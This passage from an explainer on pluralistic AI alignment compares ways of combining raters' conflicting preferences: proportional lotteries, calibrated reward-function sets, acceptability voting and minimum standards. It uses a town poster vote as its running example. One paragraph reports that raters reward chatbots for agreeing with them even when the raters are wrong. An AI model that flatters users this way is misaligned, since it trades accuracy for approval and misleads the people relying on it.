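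It's also impossible to tell from pairwise comparisons alone how many people rank each option first. In the town, 60% rank the posters A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. In another town, 20% might rank them A, B, C, while 40% rank them A, C, B and 40% rank them B, C, A. In both towns A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each by 60 to 40. But the proportional lottery would give 40% of the probability to C in the first town and to B in the second.

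Kim and colleagues therefore use upper limits on the share of people who rank each option first. Those people must all prefer the option to its strongest rival, so their share can't exceed the option's lowest win rate. The limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives A about 43% of the probability and B and C about 29% each. Every group's favourite then gets at least 71% of its proportional share, whichever town produced the comparisons.

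If one option beats every other by a majority, a rule that always serves it must give it all the probability, so no rule can do this and also guarantee every favourite some share. Kim and colleagues' method has a setting that moves between the two aims. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time but gave some people's favourites no probability. The most proportional setting gave every favourite at least about half its proportional share, but its choices beat a randomly chosen film only 60% of the time. Protection was much weaker when they trained a language model on invented preferences among ten colours, where the worst-served favourite got 9% of its proportional share.

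The method also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, but the gain is measured only by the probability of the group's favourite. If the minority pretended to prefer A to B, it could raise C's probability from 29% to 40%, but B's probability would fall to zero and the minority's average utility would drop from 2.6 to 2.

### Keeping a set of reward functions

Another way to preserve disagreement is to replace the single reward function with a small weighted set. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that favour one reply equals the share of raters who prefer it. For the posters, a function with weight 0.6 that ranks them A, B, C and another with weight 0.4 that ranks them C, B, A would form a perfectly calibrated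 set.

The developer needs several raters to judge the same pair, to see what share of them prefers each answer, but doesn't need to know who the raters are. Halpern and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε functions are enough for an average squared error of ε, however many raters there are. In their experiments, the sets of functions they trained matched raters' splits better than the best single function could. A single function is a weak baseline, though, because by their definition it predicts a unanimous vote on every pair.

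A calibrated set need not describe the real groups, because the second town's rankings would fit the first town's comparisons equally well. It also doesn't determine which poster to print. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several replies, letting them choose a function that suits them, picking a function at random, or merging the replies into one. Only the last two produce a single answer. Picking at random is the proportional lottery again, and merging requires a rule for what to keep.

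Some functions in a set might express extreme views, so Halpern and colleagues show how to remove outliers. They measure how often each function disagrees with a random rater. If a set is perfectly calibrated, removing every function that disagrees more than 11 times as often as the best possible function does leaves a squared error of at most 0.01. But this measure can't distinguish dangerous views from rare ones. If a minority disagreed with everyone else about every pair, its function would count as an outlier once the minority fell below about 8% of raters.

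### Asking what people can accept

All these rules start from what people prefer, which may exaggerate the conflict. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue that raters who would choose different replies may still find the same replies acceptable. In their example, one reply dates Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Someone who prefers one reply may also accept the other.

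Twenty Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three replies and could accept as many as they liked. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Choosing a single winner for each of these prompts would discard other replies that most participants accepted.

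The 79% is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all replies. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies. The result shows that these participants were fairly easy to satisfy, but not that they agreed on which replies were acceptable. A forced choice between replies would have hidden how easy they were to satisfy.

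If the council can measure acceptability, it could use that to choose instead. Suppose residents accept any poster worth at least 4 to them. Then 60% of them accept A, and everybody accepts B and C. The council could rule out A and let people vote between B and C, and B would win. But the result depends on the threshold. If people accept only posters worth at least 5, C is the only one everybody accepts, and if they require 6, the minority accepts nothing. Residents also have a reason to set their thresholds strategically, since anyone who calls everything except A unacceptable improves A's chances.

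Some questions may have no acceptable middle position. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported continued privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. A chatbot can describe both positions in one reply, but a government has to adopt a policy.

### Preferences that should not count

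A more basic objection is that some preferences deserve no weight, however a developer combines them. Kazeev and Phan (2026) give two kinds of example in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. First, raters reward chatbots for agreeing with them, even when the raters are wrong and say they want accuracy. Second, many people hold views that AI companies publicly reject. For instance, about 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and a system that faithfully reflected local opinion would have to endorse that view wherever it was common.

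Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that preferences can't override. The system should aim for competence, meaning that its help actually works, within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It can't trade these limits for approval, so it shouldn't lie however much people would approve of the answer. If no helpful answer meets the limits, the system should decline. It should still follow preferences on style, local conventions and trade-offs such as growth against conservation.

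One objection is that this floor reflects a particular culture, and that nobody elected the people who wrote it. Kazeev and Phan accept that their proposal comes from a tradition, but argue that its standards can be checked against outcomes rather than opinion, such as whether a forecast comes true or a business plan succeeds. They add that majorities have often endorsed discrimination, and that aligning AI to "aggregate preference" in practice means following whichever raters a company happened to hire.

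The defence works better for accuracy than for the moral cases. Physical punishment at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a chatbot could recommend it without saying anything false. Competence would exclude this advice only if it is measured by the child's wellbeing. Kazeev and Phan themselves say that when people disagree about the goal, choosing the outcome is a legitimate trade-off between values. To rule out such advice reliably, a developer would probably need a further constraint, such as a list of rights, and would have to defend it on moral grounds.

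A floor also doesn't replace a rule for combining preferences. Suppose poster A shows a beach the town doesn't have, so the council rejects it as dishonest. Majority voting, the Borda rule and average utility then all select B, but choosing the option with the best worst case still selects C. A proportional lottery gives B a 60% chance and C a 40% chance.

According to Kazeev and Phan, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences, but want everyone affected to negotiate the standards an AI system should follow. Kazeev and Phan worry that people with harmful values would write those values into the agreement. One advantage of negotiation over the rules above is that the parties can bargain over several decisions at once and propose new options. The minority might accept poster A this year in return for choosing the next one, or someone might propose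 a fourth poster that both groups like better than B.
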